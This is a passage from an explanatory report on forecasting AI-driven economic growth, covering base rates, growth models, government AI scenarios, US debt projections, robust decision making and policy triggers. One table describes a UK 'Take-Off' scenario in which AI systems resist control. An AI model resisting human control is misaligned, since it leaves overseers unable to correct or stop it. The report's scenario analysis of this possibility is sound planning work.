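The formula assumes that the yearly chance of a jump never changes, which is doubtful for AI. The chance could rise as AI takes over more of its own development, or fall if developers run short of chips or money. Forecasters also don't know the rate. If a forecaster thinks 1 percent and 5 percent a year are equally likely, the chance of a jump within 40 years is 60 percent, lower than the 70 percent for a known rate of 3 percent. If ten years pass without a jump, the lower rate becomes more likely, but the forecaster's estimate for the next year should fall only slightly, from 3 percent to about 2.6 percent.

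### Where the yearly chance could come from

Surveys are one source of yearly rates for these models. The economists' 14 percent chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030 is equivalent to a constant chance of about 3 percent a year over five years. But rates taken from surveys are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys of AI researchers held a year apart. That shift raises the equivalent constant yearly chance from about 1.8 to 2.8 percent.

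Past technologies also show that large jumps in progress happen, though rarely. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined nearly 40 technological trends and in 2020 reported ten events that each moved some measure forward by more than a century of progress at its earlier pace. The events include the first atomic bomb, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the discovery of a superconductor in 1987.

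Turning those ten events into a yearly rate requires more assumptions. If the trends covered a century each on average, ten jumps in about 4,000 years of data would give a rate of 0.25 percent a year for any one trend. This may be too high, because AI Impacts searched for jumps and included many trends that people had suggested as likely examples. But AI progress has many measures, and if 20 independent measures each had a 0.25 percent chance of jumping in a given year, the chance of at least one jump would be about 5 percent. So the same history can support a rate well below 3 percent or well above it, depending on what the forecaster counts as a jump.

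The rate implied by economic history is far lower. If only the agricultural and industrial revolutions count as comparable changes, there have been two in roughly 12,000 years, or less than 0.02 percent a year. This rate is a weak guide to a century in which thousands of researchers are trying to build transformative AI, but it is still a good reason not to treat every technical jump as a possible jump in growth.

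A jump in a technical measure often has little immediate economic effect. The 1858 Atlantic cable cut the time to send a message from many days to hours, but it failed within about a month, and a lasting connection was not made until 1866. The atomic bomb released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The economists in the survey expect a similar delay for AI. Even if progress is rapid and AI surpasses people at most tasks, they expect it to assist with only 24 percent of American working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

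To estimate the chance of a jump in growth, a forecaster multiplies the chance of a capability jump by the chance that firms then deploy the new AI widely enough to raise growth that much. The economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 14 percent and, if that progress happens, the chance of growth of 7 percent or more in the late 2040s at about 10 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 percent, but the full probability should be higher because AI could also advance rapidly after 2030.

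### How growth models produce an explosion

Economists also use growth models to estimate what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. They usually call growth explosive when it reaches about 30 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, finds that standard growth models consistently produce explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. But they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even if such AI arrives, because regulation, physical limits or something the models omit could prevent it.

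In an ordinary economy, capital has diminishing returns because the number of workers grows slowly. If capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 32 percent. If machines can do all the work, an economy can build more workers as well as more equipment, so doubling the machines doubles output. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can reinvest:

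*growth = share of output invested / value of capital per unit of yearly output − depreciation*

Under full automation, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output, with capital worth 2.5 years of output and depreciation of 5 percent, grows at 0.20/2.5 − 0.05 = 3 percent a year, so full automation alone is not enough for a growth explosion. If AI systems were so productive that capital was worth only one year of output, and the economy invested 40 percent, growth would be 35 percent.

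Research can make growth speed up. When people do the research, the supply of new ideas depends on the number of researchers. If AI does it, a larger economy can run more AI researchers, whose ideas make the economy larger still. Suppose the growth rate starts at 3 percent and rises in proportion to the size of the economy. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4. The endless series of doubling times adds up to about 33 years, at which point output in the equation becomes infinite. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or time long before that, so the date shows only when the model must break down.

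Whether this acceleration happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If each advance takes much more research than the last, the extra AI researchers may only keep progress steady. The acceleration also depends on whether AI can do all the necessary tasks.

### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, described a detailed model of this kind in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment in chips and software increases the computing power available for AI. More computing power allows AI to perform a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each task. Those workers raise output, part of which pays for more chips and software.

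GATE models investment in better chips and AI software, but it doesn't include AI automating research or raising total factor productivity in the rest of the economy. The rapid growth it projects comes from adding digital workers, so doubting that AI will speed up science isn't enough reason for a forecaster to dismiss the result.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that growth becomes explosive once AI can do 50 to 70 percent. They then add three obstacles to the model: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

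The model's near-term figures are much too high. By default, it predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also puts optimal AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, more than 40 times what the world invested in data centres that year. Adding uncertainty and weaker research incentives lowers the starting level of AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far above the actual level.

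GATE has no separate delay for adoption. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise people's long-run welfare, without having to persuade organisations such as insurers to change their procedures. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the investment gap is some evidence that the world spends too little on AI, but it is at least as good evidence that the model leaves out obstacles that investors can see. They also point out that some critics fault GATE for ignoring robotics and slow diffusion, while others fault it for leaving out AI that rapidly improves its own software. The model's errors could therefore go either way, though they don't necessarily cancel out.

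### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach much lower growth rates with a model in which AI can also automate research. They call the tasks that machines can't yet do well "weak links" because these tasks limit output however good machines become at everything else. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses would still need someone to perform operations.

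The strength of this constraint depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

*(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

where σ is the elasticity, which must be below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.61.

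| Elasticity | A third of the economy automated | 95 percent automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times the output | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.61 | 1.9 times | About 100 times |

With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, infinite productivity in a third of the economy therefore raises output by less than a fifth. The gain happens only once, however long it takes. GATE produces larger effects because it uses a higher elasticity and because, by default, displaced workers move immediately to the tasks that AI can't do, which relieves the shortage there.

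Jones and Tonetti ran their model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, output becomes infinite around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones likewise concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have removed the vast majority of weak links.

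The historical estimate behind the slower result is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change.

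Critics who expect faster growth mostly dispute how soon machines will remove the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to the weight economists give to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the same model, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Jones also co-wrote Korinek's scenarios, one of which has American growth at 15 percent in 2030. The same economist can therefore get very different growth rates from similar theory, depending on how many tasks AI takes over and how quickly.

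Past data can't show whether AI will eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti therefore ran versions of their model in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks, the human share shrinks towards zero, or machines take over every task. A forecaster who uses such a model has to assign each version a probability, and that judgement can affect the forecast more than anything estimated from past data.

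As AI spreads, the elasticity becomes easier to estimate from the share of spending that goes to the work AI makes cheap. If that share holds steady or rises, weak links are holding growth back less than Jones and Tonetti assume.

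## Scenarios, stress tests and plans with triggers

Planners can work out how each of their options would turn out if growth jumped, even if they can't agree how likely a jump is. Scenario planning replaces the single forecast with several detailed futures and tests a decision against all of them. A stress test is narrower and checks whether an existing plan would still work after one chosen shock.

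### From a decision to a list of warning signs

The method starts with a decision, because scenarios written without one tend to become interesting stories that nobody uses. Suppose a benefits agency has to replace the computer system that handles unemployment claims, and the new one must last until the late 2030s. Its planners could go through seven steps:

1. State the decision. The agency has to choose how many claims a week its system and staff should be able to handle.
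2. Separate what is already settled from what isn't. Nearly everyone who will be working in 2036 is alive today, so the size of the workforce is fairly predictable. The number of people who will lose their jobs to AI isn't.
3. Pick the uncertainties that matter most to this decision. Here they are how many jobs AI eliminates and how suddenly. AI's effect on physics research can be ignored.
4. Combine the possible answers and drop the combinations that add nothing. Few or many losses, arriving slowly or suddenly, make four futures. The present system could cope with few losses at either speed, so those two can be merged.
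5. Put numbers on each future. "Many and sudden" might mean that claims triple within six months and stay there for three years.
6. Try every option in every future and look for the ones that fail badly somewhere.
7. List the early signs that would show which future is arriving, and decide who will watch them.

### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known example comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led the scenario work of the early 1970s, which he described in two 1985 articles in *Harvard Business Review*. Oil demand had grown steadily for years, and most managers expected supply to grow with it. Wack's team asked whether the producing countries would want to supply that much. Several would soon earn more from oil than they could usefully spend, which gave them a reason to leave it in the ground.

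In 1972 the team showed Shell's directors one group of scenarios in which the oil supply was disrupted and another in which smooth growth continued. For growth to continue, companies had to find enormous new reserves, producing countries had to pump as much as importers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt a system with almost no spare capacity. Wack called these conditions "three miracles". In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and by January the oil price had roughly quadrupled.

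The team had not predicted the date, but Wack says that Shell slowed its investment in refineries sooner than its rivals did. He estimated that at first no more than a third of the company's main decision-makers were acting on the scenarios. The scenarios didn't protect Shell from other mistakes. In 1973 it bought half of General Atomic, a reactor maker, and lost heavily when utilities cancelled their orders. The usual account of Shell's success comes largely from the people who ran the exercise, and nobody can say how the company would have done without the scenarios.

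Evidence from experiments is a little better. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that working through scenarios led business students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which usually helps because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded. But the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that scenarios could make experts' forecasts worse. Experts who imagined many detailed futures gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent, because each story seemed likely once they had pictured it.

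Few studies have tested whether scenario planning improves an organisation's performance. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios with those that didn't, and found mixed results. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since well-run firms may be more likely to plan. The main argument for scenario planning is therefore its effect on how people think about uncertainty.

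### Three official sets of AI scenarios

The broadest official set of scenarios is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. Its scenarios differ in AI capability, access to the best models, security, adoption, labour displacement and cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Minimal growth effect, few kinds of job lost |
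| Open Frontier | Much the same, but freely available models nearly match the best | Modest growth effect, considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | A boom, with many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | Much the same | Large productivity gains, widespread job losses, profits mostly going abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Substantial growth, widespread job losses, AI systems that resist control |

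The original 2023 exercise had five uncertainties with two extremes each, giving 32 combinations. Staff cut these to 13 by removing those that made no sense, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition kept most of this framework but separated job losses from adoption.

None of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios has AI that matches most people while most firms carry on much as before. Many economists consider that future likely, and it is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely adopted. A department could therefore test its policy against all five and never consider a long lag between capability and deployment.

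The OECD's scenarios differ only in AI capability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it continues, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. A finance ministry would have to add its own assumptions about adoption to estimate growth or employment from these scenarios.

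The two sets of scenarios also differ in their lowest case. The OECD paper treats a plateau at about the level of late 2025 as plausible, while even the lowest British capability score means AI substantially better than today's. Because the OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025, AI would already be ahead of its stalled scenario if progress stopped now.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published Anton Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* in its magazine in December 2023. His three scenarios differ in how soon AI can do everything people can: not in the foreseeable future, within 20 years, or within five. In the first, wages keep rising. In the other two, output grows much faster, but wages eventually collapse as machines take over the last tasks. Korinek is an academic, so these are not IMF forecasts.

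| Scenarios | What varies | Probabilities | Known effect on a baseline or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, with no new British policy | None, outside its scope | None, though departments used the earlier set to test policies |
| OECD paper | AI's capability | None, because of the uncertainty | None |
| IMF article | Date of human-level AI | None | None |

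The OECD paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

Britain's AI scenarios are hard to reconcile with its official forecast. The Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of the country's continued productivity growth. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published its baseline a month later and included only a small addition for AI. Both can be right only if productivity would hardly grow without AI, which the OBR doesn't argue. Neither publication shows how the Transformation Economy scenario would affect public debt.

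### Four futures for American debt

Two American exercises from 2026 attach budget figures to AI scenarios. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) 30-year projection, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent. That projection already includes a small effect from AI, and the paper's AI effects are additional. TFP growth here means total factor productivity growth in nonfarm businesses, which CBO expects to be 1.1 percent a year.

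| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Loss of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136 percent of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126 percent |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | About 126 percent |
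| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126 percent |

Most of the improvement comes from assuming that spending won't keep up with the economy. In the first scenario, GDP ends up 16 percent higher and debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's projection. Of those points, 30 come from pensions, public services and other programmes growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue. If Congress let all that spending keep pace, the reduction would be only about 9 points and debt would still reach about 166 percent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be partly illusory because most of these categories, apart from pensions and health care, have stayed roughly stable relative to GDP for decades.

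Inequality helps the federal budget here because the top fifth of households pays an average tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth, and at a 25.9 percent tax rate debt would be 94 points of GDP lower. But all of its extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes at 15 percent, so debt would be only 49 points lower. The lower tax rate accounts for the 45-point difference, which is larger than the whole gain in the first scenario.

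The third result rests on the generous assumption that having about 3 million people out of work at any time doesn't reduce GDP, because others work longer or become more productive. None of the debt figures includes new help for people who lose their jobs. A universal payment of $15,000 a year, one response that Dynan and colleagues discuss, would cost over $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest.

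Even the fourth scenario less than doubles TFP growth, well short of the threefold to fivefold rise that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors would call transformative. To prepare for transformative AI, a treasury would need to add a fifth scenario with much faster TFP growth.

### Ten years and five offsets

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, Brookings Institution, 2026) covers only the next ten years but includes more of AI's side effects. It models an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. In the ordinary boom, the annual deficit falls from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent.

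Five effects could then take back more than half of this gain. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives figures for most of them:

- Better medicine adds up to 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, who draw pensions and health benefits.
- Labour force participation falls by 3 percent, or about 6 million people, and some of them need income support.
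- Income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes less.
- Higher interest rates add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
- An arms race in AI adds over $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

The $2.2 trillion in the headline is about 5 percent of the GDP expected in 2036, so it must be the saving in that single year, and half of it is $1.1 trillion. Interest and an average year's share of the defence spending come to less than $100 billion. Nearly all the loss must therefore come from longer lives, fewer workers and lower taxes on profits, so a planner who doubts that the arms race will happen has little reason to expect a much better result.

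The Budget Lab at Yale found a similar proportion, though with smaller numbers, when it put the forecasts from Karger and colleagues' survey into its budget model. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, report that AI lowers the 2035 deficit by 1.63 percent of GDP in the survey's middle case, but by only 0.78 percent if some people leave the labour force and the government spends money on displaced workers.

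Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth has by far the largest effect on the deficit of any variable they consider. Their exercise helps show how much of the gains from a boom would go to the government, but they assume the size of the boom.

Congress doesn't seem to have acted on any of this. Elmendorf, who led CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effects on taxes and spending. He also said he would forecast a bigger boost from AI than CBO's 0.1 points, though he didn't think anybody could know the right number.

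### Choosing a plan that does tolerably everywhere

Robust decision making is a method for finding a plan that performs acceptably across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The benefits agency, for example, can keep its old system (no preparation), buy one that it can expand quickly (partial), or buy that system and also hire and train extra staff now (full). AI then displaces workers either gradually or abruptly. The costs below include the agency's spending and the harm to people whose claims go unpaid. Full preparation costs less in the abrupt world because the extra staff have work to do.

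| Preparation | Cost if gradual | Cost if abrupt | Regret if gradual | Regret if abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Partial | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Full | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for the scenario that occurs. If the change is abrupt, the best plan costs 20 and making no preparation costs 100, so the regret from not preparing is 80. Partial preparation has the smallest maximum regret, and the agency can work this out without estimating any probabilities.

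Probabilities still help. If p is the chance of an abrupt change, the expected cost is 100p with no preparation, 10 + 30p with partial preparation and 30 − 10p with full preparation. No preparation is cheapest when p is below one in seven, or about 14 percent, full preparation is cheapest when p is above one half, and partial preparation is cheapest in between. The agency therefore doesn't have to decide whether p is 20 or 40 percent, because partial preparation is the cheapest plan in both cases.

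Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 almost exactly that break-even probability, but abrupt job losses by then must be less likely than rapid progress. The agency also has to consider the years after 2030.

A flaw in minimising the largest regret is that the answer can depend on options nobody chooses. Suppose a consultant proposes a fourth plan that costs 45 in the gradual world and nothing in the abrupt one. Partial preparation now has a regret of 40 in the abrupt world, and full preparation becomes the choice with a largest regret of 30, although none of the original costs has changed. Planners should therefore check the expected costs too.

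Real applications test a plan in hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures, rather than two, and look for what the failures have in common. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the method. When RAND researchers tested a southern California water agency's long-term plan, it failed mainly in futures where a drier climate coincided with other setbacks. Planners can then strengthen the plan against those conditions and ask how likely the conditions would have to be to justify the expense. The result still depends on the model that generates the futures. If the model has no way for AI to change employment abruptly, even ten thousand runs won't show whether the plan would survive such a change.

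### Designing a trigger

A plan can also start cheaply and expand when a measurable event, chosen in advance, triggers the next part. Dynan and colleagues suggest that help for displaced workers start if unemployment stays above a set level, and that the government begin buying company shares if capital's share of income rises above a set threshold.

The measure used as a trigger has to distinguish between futures that call for different action. Federal debt doesn't, since it is about the same in three of the four scenarios. Productivity is too noisy, as shown by how long it took to recognise past changes. Unemployment figures are published every month, but they count only people who are looking for work, and in the fourth scenario about two thirds of the displaced workers leave the labour force. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would reflect both the displaced workers who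 are looking for work and those who have left the labour force.

Thresholds are hard to set. In the United States, the Extended Benefits programme automatically lengthens unemployment payments in a state when its unemployment rate is high enough. The main trigger also requires the rate to be at least 20 percent above its average for the same period in the previous two years. After the 2007–09 recession, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so Congress had to let states compare with an earlier year to keep them from losing the extra payments. The 20 percent requirement would also not be met if AI eliminated jobs gradually. In Dynan and colleagues' third scenario, unemployment rises by one percentage point over a decade, which would never put it 20 percent above its recent average.

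A threshold based on the level of a series avoids that problem but is vulnerable to changes in measurement. If a government had promised to act once 15 percent of American firms used AI, the Census Bureau's new question would have set off the trigger in November 2025, even though there was very little new adoption.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting. A law that takes effect automatically avoids the delay that followed the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s, when much of the policy debate began only after the damage was entrenched. Such a law may also be the only way to tax or share profits from AI if the owners of most of the capital gain political influence in the meantime, though a later legislature can still repeal it. For spending that is hard to reverse, such as building a power station, it makes more sense for the trigger to require a named official to review the evidence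 and decide within a fixed time.

The response must also take no longer than the warning allows. A signal six months before demand rises does not help a grid planner whose transformers take years to arrive. Benefits programmes have the same problem. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped Americans who lost their jobs to foreign trade, served 107,454 workers in its last full year at a cost of $633.6 million, according to The Center Square. Its authorisation lapsed in 2022. Serving three million displaced workers, 28 times as many, would cost about $18 billion a year at the same rate per person. The government could afford that, but no office could recruit the staff at short notice. Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest starting a small, modernised version now.

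Elmendorf would open such a programme to people who lose their jobs for any reason. This would also simplify the trigger, because nobody would have to prove that AI caused a layoff.

Triggers for rare events will produce many false alarms. Suppose abrupt change has a 3 percent chance of starting in any year, and an indicator detects it 90 percent of the time but goes off in 5 percent of ordinary years. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.03 × 0.9 = 2.7 percent a year, and the chance of a false one is 0.97 × 0.05 = 4.9 percent. When the alarm sounds, the chance of abrupt change is about 36 percent.

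A 36 percent probability is still enough for the benefits agency to act, because partial preparation is much cheaper on average than none, though full preparation isn't yet worthwhile. The agency could buy the expandable system after the first alarm and hire staff only if a second indicator also went off. If the second indicator had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both going off would raise the probability to about 91 percent. In practice an ordinary recession could set off both, so the second indicator should measure something a recession wouldn't produce, such as output rising while employment falls.

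This calculation omits how ministers react to repeated false alarms. After two or three, they may stop funding the response or quietly raise the threshold. A first step that is useful anyway, such as replacing an old computer system, is easier to defend after a false alarm.

### Scenarios without probabilities

None of the official sets includes estimates of how likely its scenarios are, and critics object that this lets planners ignore the ones they dislike. A minister can read all five British scenarios, agree that they are plausible, and still plan only for Slow Burn. Presenting three scenarios makes this easier, because readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast.

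Scenario writers have reasons for leaving out probabilities. Dynan and colleagues call assigning them "exceedingly difficult", and the Government Office for Science argues that calculating them can't resolve deep uncertainty. A published probability for Take-Off, such as 8 percent, would dominate the news and imply more precision than anyone has. Tetlock's results also suggest that people who have just read five vivid stories are likely to overestimate the chance of each.

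But a decision about whether to prepare still implies a probability, even if nobody states one. If the benefits agency wants to minimise its expected costs and doesn't prepare, it is acting as if the chance of abrupt change is below one in seven. Planners can publish that break-even figure without claiming to know the true probability. A minister who rejects the preparation then has to argue that the chance is lower, and others can challenge that argument.

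A scenario can also influence decisions without a probability if its results have consequences for the people deciding. Each year the US Federal Reserve tests large banks against a severe recession without saying how likely that recession is. The losses it projects for a bank help determine how much capital the bank must hold, so executives can't dismiss the scenario as far-fetched. The Federal Reserve still makes a rough judgement of likelihood when it decides how severe the recession should be.

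A treasury could set itself a similar test by showing, with each budget, how it would meet its commitments if AI cut total wages by an amount equal to 10 percent of GDP within five years. In Britain, at the OBR's tax rates, ministers would have to explain how they would cover a shortfall of 1.9 percent of GDP.
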